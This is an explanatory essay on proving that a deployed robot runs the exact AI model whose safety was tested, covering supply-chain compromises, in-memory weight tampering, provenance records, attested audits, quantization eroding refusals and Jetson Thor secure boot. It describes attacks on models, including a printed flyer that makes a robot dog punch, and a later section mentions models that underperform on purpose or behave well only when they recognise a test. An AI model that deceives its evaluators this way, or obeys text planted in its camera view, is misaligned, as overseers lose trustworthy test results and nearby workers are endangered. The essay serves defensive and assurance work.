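In December 2024, attackers got into the automated system that builds software for Ultralytics, a company whose object-detection models run on many cameras and robots, and planted a cryptocurrency miner in two releases. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, traced the attack afterwards. Both releases carried genuine signed statements of origin because the real build system had produced them. Days later, the attackers used a stolen upload token to publish two more releases, which lacked the statements. Requiring signed statements would therefore have blocked only the second pair.

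Attackers can also compromise the tools that AI developers rely on. *Architectural Backdoors* cites a recent attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, as evidence that trusted AI components can carry an attacker's changes to everyone who reuses them.

A stolen signing key is worse for the buyer than a tampered build, because the thief can sign any model at any time and every check will pass. In 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them. Such thefts can begin with malware like the password stealer in the fake OpenAI repository, which collected login tokens and the keys that developers use to reach servers.

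Even if the maker keeps the signing key in a hardware device, an intruder on the build server may be able to request signatures from that device. If the key is stolen, the maker has to revoke it and tell every robot to stop accepting it, and a robot that stays offline won't get the message.

### Updates and installation

Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. Signatures protect well against a compromised update service if the robot checks them. In February 2026, the developer of the text editor Notepad++ disclosed that intruders at its former hosting provider had spent months of 2025 redirecting some users' update requests to malicious files. The attack was possible because the updater did not check downloads strictly enough. It now verifies the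 installer's signature and certificate.

Rollback prevention stops a compromised update service from reinstalling an old signed version. But the service can still hold back a safety fix, and someone outside the robot has to notice that it never arrived.

A model can also change after it arrives. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia software for AI agents, to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a local machine. From there they persistently poisoned a model's behaviour. The next signature check would catch such a change only if the manifest covers the altered file.

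### Tampering underneath the model

A model can still be altered after the computer has loaded it from a correct file. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company and Nvidia in which compromised infrastructure affected a model without being detected by traditional security tools. The model's weights sit in memory while it runs, and software or hardware with enough privileges can change them there. The report, as quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model that produces the answers.

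*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports two examples in which a team altered model weights remotely. One model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

The attacker first needs a good deal of access. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, explains that the attack starts from one of two server components: a data processing unit, which handles network traffic and has its own processor, or the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain protections must also be switched off. Nvidia reportedly responded that the industry already knew of such attacks and that strong memory protections block them. Both accounts can be true, in which case the risk depends on how operators configure their machines.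 Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

The demonstration used server hardware, so it applies most directly to robots that send their camera images to a model in the cloud. It also matters for build servers, where a change to the weights in memory during conversion could end up in the file the maker signs. A robot's own computer has fewer components of this kind, but Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Every robot that runs a model on board has these. A signature check before loading does not detect any of these changes.

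### Records of how a model was made

Since a signature says nothing about what happened before signing, the software industry has developed records that describe a product's origins and ingredients. Build provenance describes how a file was produced, and a bill of materials lists what went into it. Three formats matter most for models:

| Record | Who produces it | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA build provenance | The build platform, automatically | Hashes of the finished files, the platform's identity, the build settings, and the source files and other inputs |
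| CycloneDX bill of materials | The supplier, often with a software tool | The model's version and hashes, earlier models it came from, datasets, architecture, test results, intended uses and limitations |
| SPDX 3.0 bill of materials | The supplier, often with a software tool | The type of model, training details, test results, limitations and energy use; for datasets, their size, how people collected them, the sensors used and known biases |

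SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an OpenSSF specification with three levels for builds. At Level 1, a provenance record exists, but a dishonest supplier could easily fake it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform creates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own instructions. The Ultralytics attackers got in through a cache that several builds shared, a kind of interference that Level 3 forbids.

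For the warehouse robot, provenance would be most useful at the conversion step. The record would give the hashes of the weights that went into the build server and the engines that came out. An auditor could compare the weights' hash with the one in the test report, and the engines' hash with the engines on the robot. This would expose a maker that had converted the wrong weights. However, the auditor would have to trust the build platform, and SLSA doesn't guarantee a complete list of inputs even at Level 3. Training is harder to cover, because it may run for weeks across many machines that were never set up as a build platform.

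CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for listing software components and later added fields for models and datasets. Their entries are the supplier's claims, and a supplier may leave out a dataset or not know that one contains poisoned episodes.

A bill of materials becomes more useful once somebody discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model two years after its release, a maker with good records can search for that model's hash, find every version it fine-tuned from that model, and tell the warehouse which robots to stop. Without those records, the maker would have to work out which base model each of its models came from using old files and its engineers' memories.

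## Showing that the signed model is the one whose safety was tested

Provenance records can trace the warehouse robot's engines back to the weights a laboratory says it tested. They don't show that the laboratory ran the tests, or that the model still behaves the same after conversion. A valid hash also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a dangerous model can have one. For a test result to apply to the robot's model, somebody has to attach the result to the hash of the tested model so that any change to either is detectable.

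The laboratory could do this by signing a statement that contains the hash of the model's manifest, the hashes of the test program and test data, the settings and the score. The warehouse's owner would check the signature and compare the model's hash with the one the robot reports. This works if the owner trusts the laboratory and the maker is willing to hand over its weights, which many makers aren't. Laboratories also have a reason to keep their test questions secret, because a maker that sees them in advance can train its model to pass the test.

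### Running the test inside protected hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the maker and the auditor don't have to show each other their files. Their design has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model needs converting to lower precision, the maker sends it encrypted to a TEE. The TEE converts it and signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the result.
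2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE proves which program it is running. The maker then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and data. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the signed result in a public log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the signed results, loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that covers the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

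The third step would have to run on the warehouse robot's own computer. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator must prove in court after an accident that the model driving at the time had passed its audit. The same check would detect if an engineer had installed the wrong version by mistake.

Their prototype ran a language model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the paper's listed prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, running the model in a TEE costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches the same processors without a TEE. The team expects GPUs with their own TEEs to reduce the multiple to about five. A maker could afford even the higher cost for a test run once per model version,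 but a robot can't work at a hundredth of its normal speed.

Everyone involved must also trust the company that makes the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware, so that each buyer can choose which result to believe. But a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the weights. Secret tests also leave the buyer dependent on the auditor. The warehouse's owner can confirm that the model got a certain score on a certain test, but can't see whether the test was any good.

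### Property cards with evidence

AI companies often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training and test scores. Buyers usually have to trust that the card is accurate. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first system for backing such cards with signed evidence from a TEE. The system ran the training, the test or a single prediction inside an Intel TEE, which signed hashes of the inputs and outputs. Buyers still needed a certificate from an outside body they trusted for facts that a computer can't measure, such as where a dataset came from.

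Laminator handled small classifiers on ordinary processors. Large models need GPUs, and their datasets may not fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large language models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU that both have TEEs. For a test, the signed evidence contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score, along with the GPU's report on itself. For a conversion, it contains hashes of the model before and after. A buyer could therefore confirm that the converted file came from the published model and that the converted file itself earned the score.

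When the test data stay on an ordinary disk, someone who controls the machine could replace hard questions with easy ones after the data are first hashed. PAL*M prevents this by hashing each record, along with its position in the dataset, as the program reads it. It multiplies these hashes modulo a large prime, so the final value doesn't depend on the reading order.

The evidence added little time to long jobs with the 8-billion-weight Llama model, as these averages show. Both columns give times for work run in a TEE, so the difference between them is the time added by the evidence alone.

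| Task | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Conversion to lower precision | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test, data on disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| One answer | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |

A single answer took almost three times as long because the system hashed all 15 gigabytes of weights for it. A robot that computes new movements many times a second would have to hash the weights once, when it loads them, and protect them another way afterwards.

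Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their guarantees. If the robot's maker runs the test on its own server, the guarantees don't rule out these attacks by the maker, which has physical access to the machine. The warehouse's owner would have better evidence if the test ran in a laboratory or a cloud company's data centre.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

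A robot's safety may depend partly on a guardrail, a program that checks what an AI system is asked to do and what it produces, and blocks anything unsafe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can prove that a guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the system private.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail into a TEE, which records the guardrail's hash. The developer then loads a private agent and its standing instructions, which the hash doesn't cover. When a user sends a request, the guardrail checks the agent's work, and the TEE signs a statement containing the guardrail's hash and a hash of the request and response. The user compares the guardrail's hash with one computed from the public code. In simulated attacks, this check caught every altered guardrail, response and statement.

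Running inside the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about 100 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one. On the warehouse robot, a guardrail might block fast movements near people, but signing a statement for each prediction would take longer than the 40 milliseconds the converted GR00T model needs to compute it.

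Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise their system as proof of safety. In their tests, one guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also look for ways around the guardrail because its code is public, and the unmeasured agent might bypass it by exploiting a flaw in the protected program. The agent in their experiments used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the signed statement identified the guardrail but not the model.

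### Whether the result survives conversion

*Attestable Audits* suggests that a provider could test a compressed model and deploy the full one, treating the test as a valid approximation. Robot makers are more likely to test the full model and deploy a compressed one. In both cases the two models have different hashes, and a signed record of the conversion shows that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike.

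Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared six language models with their converted versions, 51 combinations in all. In nine, the quality of the answers held steady or improved while the model refused far fewer harmful requests. Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common methods of converting weights to 4 bits. Some examples, in percentage points:

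| Model | Conversion method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A maker that checked only answer quality would have approved all five. The models were fairly small, and other AI models judged their answers, though a second judge didn't overturn any of the nine cases.

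Conversion doesn't always do this. In the same study, 5-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit versions in the GGUF format changed refusals by less than 3 points. Schnabl and colleagues found 10 toxic answers out of 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some evidence that moderate conversion makes models harder to trick into harmful answers. A maker therefore can't predict the effect from the number of bits and has to test the converted model.

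Research on robots has mostly measured whether they finish their tasks, which is an incomplete measure of safety because a robot can fail by stopping or by dropping a box on someone. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, ran more than 180,000 simulated attempts with four vision-language-action models. On the standard LIBERO tasks, QuantVLA, a conversion method designed for robots, lowered GR00T N1.5's score by only 0.2 points. When the researchers changed things like the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of instructions, the converted model scored 4.2 points lower than the original on the same tasks. Simpler 4-bit methods lowered the score by at most 0.6 points.

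They also found that comparing a converted model's outputs with the original's on stored images doesn't predict how well the robot will do. Two 4-bit versions of the model π0.5 had similar output errors, but one lost 2.3 points on the altered tasks and the other lost almost nothing. The second version also crashed on one camera image because a number grew too large for a 16-bit format, a fault that couldn't be predicted from its output error. Jetson AI Lab's near-perfect similarity score for its converted GR00T model came from the same kind of comparison, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

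Tests on physical robot arms show larger differences. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports 59 successes in 75 attempts at full precision, and 58, 49 and 31 for three 2-bit versions. In *Don't Lose the Future* (2026), the original model succeeded 52% of the time, one 4-bit version 47% and another 17%. *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that converting weights to 8 bits kept the success rate within 6 percentage points of the original. With 4-bit weights, also reducing the model's intermediate values to 8 bits lowered the success rate by 18 to 40 percentage points.

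A label such as "the 3-bit version" may also be too vague to identify what a laboratory tested. Xu and colleagues converted 442 layers of OpenVLA-OFT to 3 bits, and its success rate on long simulated tasks fell from 92.5% to 8%. When they left one of those layers unconverted, with 28,672 of the model's 7.4 billion weights, the success rate was 93.5%.

### Software, instructions and learning after the test

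A robot can perform differently when the same weights run in different software. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit π0.5 file in two inference programs. Both did well on the standard tasks, but on the altered ones the robot succeeded 86.6% of the time with one program and 82.9% with the other. About half the gap may come from the second program's reuse of one fixed sample of random noise. The hardware seemed to matter less. Across three kinds of GPU, including one built for robots, identical files gave the same outcome in 90% to 99% of attempts.

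Control settings also affect how well a robot performs. Xu and colleagues report that success fell when a robot carried out 50 planned actions, instead of the intended 10, before looking again. The maker could change that number without altering the weights, so a useful test report has to identify the inference program and control settings as well as the model.

The signed test result should also include the model's standing instructions. *Attestable Audits* ran its toxicity test with instructions to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user's message. A warehouse would give its robot quite different instructions, which the signed score wouldn't cover. Wording can affect movement too. When Bukhari and colleagues changed the wording of the robot's tasks, QuantVLA's version of GR00T lost 6.6 points relative to the original model.

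If the robot keeps learning in the warehouse, its weights will soon differ from the tested ones. The owner could at least see from the mismatched hash that the test result no longer applies. But if the robot stores what it learns in a separate adapter file, and the check covers only the main weights, the hash will still match even though the model has changed.

Most of the evidence on how later learning affects safety comes from language models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* cites a 2024 finding that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *Q-realign* (2026) tested ways to repair the damage, including cases where a fifth of the new training data was harmful. Its own method did best, but left the models with an average harmful score of 7.64%. PAL*M could prove both that the new weights came from the tested ones and which data changed them, but somebody would still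 have to repeat the safety test.

### A flyer that changed what a robot did

A robot can also behave dangerously with the exact model, software and settings that a laboratory approved. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, published in June 2026, describes a demonstration by VicOne, a car and robot security company, at a security conference in Taiwan. VicOne had trained a vision-language-action model for a robot dog. When the dog saw a picture of a boxer, it took a fighting stance, and when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, it made a heart shape with its front legs.

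A researcher then placed a conference flyer with large, bold text about fighting stances, combat readiness and detecting hostility over the picture of the woman. The dog's camera picked up the text, the model ran again, and the dog threw a punch instead of making the heart.

Nobody had altered the model, so its hash would have matched before and after the punch. A proof of execution would also have been valid, because the right model had processed a real camera image. VicOne trained this model itself for a staged demonstration and reports no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the trick would work on a commercial robot. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes academic research on the same danger.

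Attestation can't prevent such attacks, but it can help people respond to them. If a laboratory finds that one model obeys printed text, the maker can use the model's hash to find every robot that runs it. A warehouse operator could also ask for a test with misleading signs in view and check that the signed result covers that test.

### Identity and alignment

One objection to all of this work is that it misses what matters for alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues the goals that its developers and users intend. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test. It would then pass an attested audit, and the robot would provide strong proof that it was running that model. Schnabl and colleagues themselves cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Hidden triggers cause a similar problem. Signed evidence could also do harm if it makes buyers less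 careful, which is the risk behind Jin and colleagues' warning.

No test result applies to a robot unless someone has established which model it runs. This is true of today's question lists, and it would be true of a future test that could reliably detect hidden goals. If the maker can replace the weights after the test, even a better test doesn't protect the people working beside the robot. When something goes wrong, investigators also need the exact model to find out why the robot acted as it did.

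I think the reply justifies checking identity, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. If the warehouse's owner has only a short list of questions from the maker, the owner should pay for better tests before paying for stronger proof of the score. If the owner already has a thorough test of the 16-bit model but the robots run 4-bit engines, the next step is to test those engines and put their hashes in the report.

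## Giving the robot's computer a root of trust

A test report with the right hashes helps the warehouse's owner only if the robot can prove what it loaded. That proof starts from a root of trust, which somebody has to set up in the robot's computer, mostly at the factory. Several of the steps can't be undone, and some are difficult or impossible to do after the robot ships.

Suppose the warehouse robot's computer is a Jetson Thor, the Nvidia machine that the GR00T guide covers. Thor has hardware for the steps below, but the robot's maker has to enable that hardware.

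### Burning the maker's key into the chip

The first program to run on a Thor is the BootROM, which is fixed in the chip. It can check the signature on the next program. The maker burns fuses to set whose signatures the BootROM accepts. Fuses are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* gives the example of a fuse value of 1, which can later become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would need the lowest bit to return to 0.

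The maker creates 16 key pairs, hashes each public key, and hashes the results together into one 512-bit value for the fuses. Any of the 16 keys can sign boot software. If one of the first 15 is stolen, the maker can revoke it and use another. Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* recommends creating all 16 at the start, because the maker can burn their combined hash only once. The guide's example includes four keys for XMSS, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, although Nvidia's *Security Keys List* mentions XMSS only for Orin, Thor's predecessor.

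If the maker skips this step, anyone who can write to the robot's storage can replace the bootloader. Every later check would then depend on the replacement, including those meant to detect it.

The maker also burns a secret for the robot's identity, another that protects its stored keys, and a bit that enables the firmware TPM. Burning the SecurityMode fuse then blocks changes to all but a few of the fuses, so Nvidia's *Production Workflow* puts SecurityMode in the last batch. A maker that burns it without setting the TPM bit probably can never enable the firmware TPM on that robot.

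Copying Nvidia's examples is risky too. The guides print complete sample secrets, which anyone can read. Unlike the production template, the quick-start settings also leave out a fuse that disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection. For production, Nvidia recommends encrypting the file of fuse values, which makes it harder for factory staff to copy the secrets.

### Turning on both halves of secure boot

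The fuses protect start-up only as far as the bootloader. After that, UEFI Secure Boot has to check the operating system with its own keys. (UEFI is the standard firmware that also starts most PCs.) The maker installs a list of allowed signers and hashes, a list of blocked ones, and the keys that authorise changes to both lists.

If a maker only burns the fuses, the robot's genuine bootloader will still start an altered operating system. The robot works normally either way, so nobody may notice. An engineer can run a command on the robot to check whether UEFI Secure Boot is on. This catches an honest mistake, but an intruder who controls the operating system could make the command print "enabled".

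Nvidia's software also comes with development keys for signing firmware updates and programs for Thor's trusted environment. *Security Keys List* tells makers to replace them before production. If a maker forgets, anyone who downloads the development software may be able to sign software the robot accepts.

### Choosing a TPM and giving it an identity

The robot also needs a TPM to report what ran. According to Nvidia's *Firmware TPM*, Nvidia's version is a program that runs inside OP-TEE, a small trusted operating system. The processor isolates OP-TEE from Linux using Arm TrustZone, a hardware feature that divides a chip into a secure part and an ordinary part. The TPM can instead be a separate chip, such as the one Infineon announced for Thor in June 2026.

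A TPM proves its identity with an endorsement key, which comes with a certificate saying that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. A separate chip arrives with both from its manufacturer. A firmware TPM has neither, so somebody has to supply them during manufacture. Nvidia's *fTPM Provisioning* describes the process:

1. The manufacturer creates KDK0, a random 256-bit secret for one robot, and a second random number called the EPS seed. KDK0 goes into the fuses, along with the robot's serial number.
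2. Software at the factory calculates the robot's endorsement keys from these values.
3. A certificate authority signs certificates for the keys. The manufacturer stores them with the EPS seed in an encrypted file made for that robot.
4. When the robot first starts, its firmware TPM repeats the calculation, gets the same keys and loads the certificates.

The calculation uses a key derivation function (KDF), which turns a secret and some other data into a new secret:

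```
Silicon ID       = KDF(KDK0, serial number)
TPM seed         = KDF(Silicon ID, constant)
Root seed        = KDF(TPM seed, constant)
Endorsement seed = KDF(root seed, serial number, EPS seed)
```

The TPM generates its endorsement keys from its endorsement primary seed. Without a certificate for those keys, a verifier can't distinguish the robot's reports from ones someone forged on a laptop.

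A careless maker can also issue worthless certificates by using the simulated certificate authority that Nvidia's tools include for testing. Production robots need a real authority. A buyer can check the issuer's name, which contains "Sim" in Nvidia's sample certificate.

Calculating the keys at the factory creates a risk for the warehouse's owner. Anyone who keeps a copy of KDK0 and the EPS seed can recalculate the endorsement keys and sign reports for a robot that isn't running. Nvidia tells the manufacturer to discard KDK0 after issuing the certificates, but a buyer can't check whether it did. The design allows a separate specialist company to handle identities, but in what Nvidia calls the common case, one company does everything, so the maker certifies its own robots.

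The calculation also doesn't depend on which firmware the robot is running. The firmware TPM is part of the software that the maker signs, so a dishonest maker could sign an altered version that reports any hashes the maker chooses. That version would have the same identity as the unaltered one.

### When an upgrade changes the identity

*Firmware TPM* warns that Jetson Linux 38.4 and later releases generate RSA endorsement keys differently from release 36.4.4. After an upgrade from 36.4.4 to one of these releases, a verifier could reject a genuine robot because its new RSA key doesn't match the one in its certificate.

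The maker can keep the old TPM software, switch to the robot's elliptic-curve key if it has one, or issue new RSA keys and certificates. Reissuing would be difficult for robots already in use, because Nvidia's tools support only offline provisioning, which happens during manufacture.

Thor probably doesn't have this problem, because the 36.x releases were for Orin. OE4T (2026), a project that builds Linux for Jetson computers, notes that 38.4 supports only Thor. According to Nvidia's *Jetson Linux Release Notes r39.2*, release 39.2 added Orin, so the problem most likely affects Orin robots moving to that version. Their owners should ask about identity keys before accepting the update.

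### What Infineon's separate chip adds

Infineon's chip is the OPTIGA TPM SLB 9672. Its press release describes a "certified, quantum-resilient root of trust" for robots, which combines standard TPM functions with some broader claims:

| Infineon's claim | What supports or limits it |
|---|---|
| Measured boot and remote attestation | Both are standard TPM 2.0 functions, and the evaluation board's data sheet names the version of the standard. The robot's boot software still has to send the measurements |
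| Operators and regulators can verify at any time that the software is genuine and unmodified | The TPM can sign a report at any time, but the report covers only what other software has measured |
| Physical isolation, with FIPS and Common Criteria security certification | The chip is separate from Thor's processor. Certifying the chip doesn't certify the robot around it |
| Protection against quantum computers | This covers updates to the chip's own firmware. The new standard algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, will come in its next generation |
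| Protected storage for the keys to AI models | The chip can guard the key to encrypted weights, but the robot has to decrypt the weights to use them |

The main advantage for the warehouse is that the robot's maker doesn't create the endorsement key, so the maker couldn't recalculate it on another computer to fake a report. However, the maker could still ship boot software that sends the chip false hashes.

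A maker that chooses the separate chip should also check how early in start-up its measurements begin. If the chip received its first measurement only once Linux was running, an altered bootloader could go unrecorded. Nvidia's *Device-Side Operations* explains measured boot on Thor using the firmware TPM. For the separate chip, Infineon's reference design would be the place to look. The connection between the separate chip and Thor is also exposed to someone who can open the robot.

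### Turning on measured boot

A TPM keeps boot measurements in platform configuration registers. Software can't write a chosen value into the registers that cover start-up. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM combines the old value with a new measurement and hashes the result:

```
new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)
```

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order, so changing any program in the chain changes the final value.

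On Thor, register 0 covers Nvidia's boot chain, including the bootloader, the trusted operating system and UEFI. UEFI then measures its own settings and the programs it starts, and records those measurements in other registers. The firmware TPM isn't running when start-up begins, so the bootloader keeps the first measurements in a log, and the TPM adds them to register 0 once it starts.

The verifier needs reference values for these registers. Nvidia provides a tool that calculates the expected value of register 0 from the maker's boot files, and an auditor with those files could calculate it independently. For the registers that UEFI fills, the maker can save the event log from a robot it knows to be good. Attestation software such as the open-source Keylime can then compare each robot with the combined list of reference values.

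A TPM can respond to commands even if nobody has turned on measured boot. *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum that ran into January 2026, describes a developer setting up a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller relative of Thor. The developer had burned the fuses, encrypted the disk and built the boot software with measured boot enabled. The board started normally, but at first Linux couldn't find the TPM.

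After the developer restarted a service and loaded a driver, the TPM responded. But registers 0 to 16 and register 23 contained only zeros, and registers 17 to 22 contained only ones. Those are starting values, so nothing seemed to have been measured.

Nvidia's support engineer noticed that the firmware and the source code came from different releases. Matching them removed the need to restart the service, and the developer later got the TPM to appear at every start. But the registers were still blank, and there was no event log. The engineer suggested checking a build setting and updating the firmware. The developer wondered whether leaving UEFI Secure Boot off was the cause, but the thread contains no confirmed answer.

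A warehouse could easily miss this failure, because the robot drives normally and the TPM still responds and can sign a report of blank registers. A verifier that checks only the signature would accept that report. An intruder could also use software that starts later to extend the blank registers with the measurements of a correct start-up. The maker therefore has to start measurement before running any software that an intruder could change.

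### Preventing a return to old versions

Without rollback prevention, an intruder could reinstall an older signed bootloader and then use a flaw that the maker has since fixed. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson computers address this with "ratcheting". Each piece of boot software has a version number, and the fuses hold the lowest number that the computer should accept. If that number is 4, the computer should refuse version 3 even though the maker signed it. The guide for a Thor-only release also lists ratchet settings.

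Raising the minimum version means burning another fuse, so the maker can do it only a limited number of times. Afterward, the maker can't return the fleet to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty. A cautious maker would try the new version on a few robots first and save the fuses for serious security fixes.

The ratchet protects the boot software. To stop someone reinstalling an old model, the maker needs a separate check on the weights.

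### The gap at the GPU

The steps so far identify which software started, but they don't protect the model while it runs on the GPU. Nvidia's server GPUs offer confidential computing, which runs GPU work in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A user on Nvidia's forum asked how to enable this on Thor, and also asked about TDISP, a protocol that protects the connection between a TEE and a device such as a GPU.

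According to the one-line reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, neither feature seems to be supported on Thor, and both are only for discrete GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. Since the wording is tentative, a maker should ask Nvidia whether this still holds for the current software before designing a robot around it.

Thor encrypts its memory by default, which protects data from someone who attaches probes to the memory chips but not from an intruder who controls Linux. Nvidia's *Memory Encryption* explains that the hardware encrypts data on the way to the chips and decrypts it on the way back, invisibly to software. The intruder could therefore read the decrypted data, just as ordinary programs do.

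If the forum reply is right, an intruder who takes over Linux after start-up could copy the warehouse robot's weights or change them while the GPU is using them. The TPM's record of the start-up would still be correct. OP-TEE would protect the robot's keys from the intruder, but it doesn't protect the model on the GPU. Thor's GPU also couldn't sign a report about itself the way the H100 did in PAL\*M.

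### What the robot's maker has to disclose

Nvidia and Infineon document what their products can do, but only the robot's maker knows which functions it turned on. A specification sheet can truthfully list a Jetson Thor even if the maker never burned a fuse. The phrase "secure boot enabled" is also vague, because it could refer to the fuses, UEFI or both.

A useful statement from the maker would list the company that issued the TPM's certificate, who had access to the identity secrets, which registers the robot fills, and the expected values for each software release. The warehouse could then test one delivered robot against the statement. Without the expected values, the owner can see that the registers aren't blank but not whether their values are correct.

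### Motor controllers and other small chips

A robot usually has small controllers for its motors, battery and sensors as well as its main computer. A motor controller with altered software could distort a correct model's movement commands, and Thor's TPM wouldn't record the alteration. Many of these controllers are too small or cheap to have their own TPM.

Some newer Arm controllers have a version of TrustZone for small chips. The secure part can hold a key and sign a report on the controller's software. As on Thor, this works only if trusted start-up code measures that software and somebody has given the chip an identity at the factory.

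DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, needs less hardware. It is a Trusted Computing Group specification for chips that have a secret of their own and can hide it after start-up. A typical start-up with DICE has four steps:

1. Fixed code in the chip hashes the first program that it is about to run.
2. It combines that hash with the chip's secret to produce a new secret.
3. It blocks access to the original secret until the next restart, then passes the new one to the first program.
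4. The first program hashes the second program, derives another secret in the same way, and signs a certificate that contains the second program's hash and public key.

When a device derives secrets from a hash of its firmware, any change to the firmware changes those secrets, so altered firmware can't sign with the original firmware's key. Thor's firmware TPM lacks this property because its identity calculation doesn't include a hash of the firmware.

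A legitimate update also changes the later keys. Designers therefore keep the first program small and rarely change it, so that the identity certified at the factory stays the same when later programs are updated. The main computer can collect the controllers' certificates and send them to the verifier with its own report.

If the maker skips this step, the warehouse can verify the model and still not know what software is driving the wheels.

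### Robots already in service

Some warehouses will want evidence from robots they bought before any of this was available. The robot's computer and the state of its fuses determine what a warehouse can add.

Robots with a Jetson Orin have the best chance. Nvidia added the firmware TPM in a software release, JetPack 6.1, so an update can install it. The identity still depends on the fuses. If the maker left them unburned, a technician would have to connect each robot to another computer by cable and burn them. If the maker locked them without the identity secret, it is probably too late to add one. Nvidia's current firmware TPM guide covers Orin and Thor but not the older Xavier, even though Nvidia has extended the life cycle of one Xavier module to early 2028.

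Some older computers can also use a separate TPM. Infineon's evaluation board for the SLB 9672 fits the connector on several Raspberry Pi models, according to Infineon's data sheet. The TPM would add a key that is hard to copy, which helps the owner tell which machine sent a report. But it wouldn't make the computer's original start-up code measure anything, so an altered Linux could still send false measurements.

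An owner could also move the model to a new computer with a proper root of trust and leave the old computer to control the motors. The evidence would then cover the model and the commands it sends, but not what the old computer does with them.

Researchers have developed timing checks for devices with no special hardware. The device must calculate a checksum over its own memory within a strict time limit. Code that hides a change should need extra steps, which would make the answer late. The verifier has to know exactly how fast the device is, and network delays can hide the extra time, so the method works better over a direct cable than across a fleet connected by Wi-Fi.

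If a robot can't be modified, an engineer can remove its storage during maintenance and hash the weights on a trusted computer. If the storage is encrypted, the maker has to provide a way to read it. This check doesn't rely on the robot's software, but it covers only what was in storage when it was removed.

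## Tying the weights to the boot record

A robot's report may leave out the model even if the maker has burned the fuses, certified the TPM and turned on measured boot. Measured boot records the programs that start the warehouse robot's computer, but the inference program reads the 6 GB of weights from disk after Linux is running. So a robot with the approved weights and one with last year's can have identical start-up measurements.

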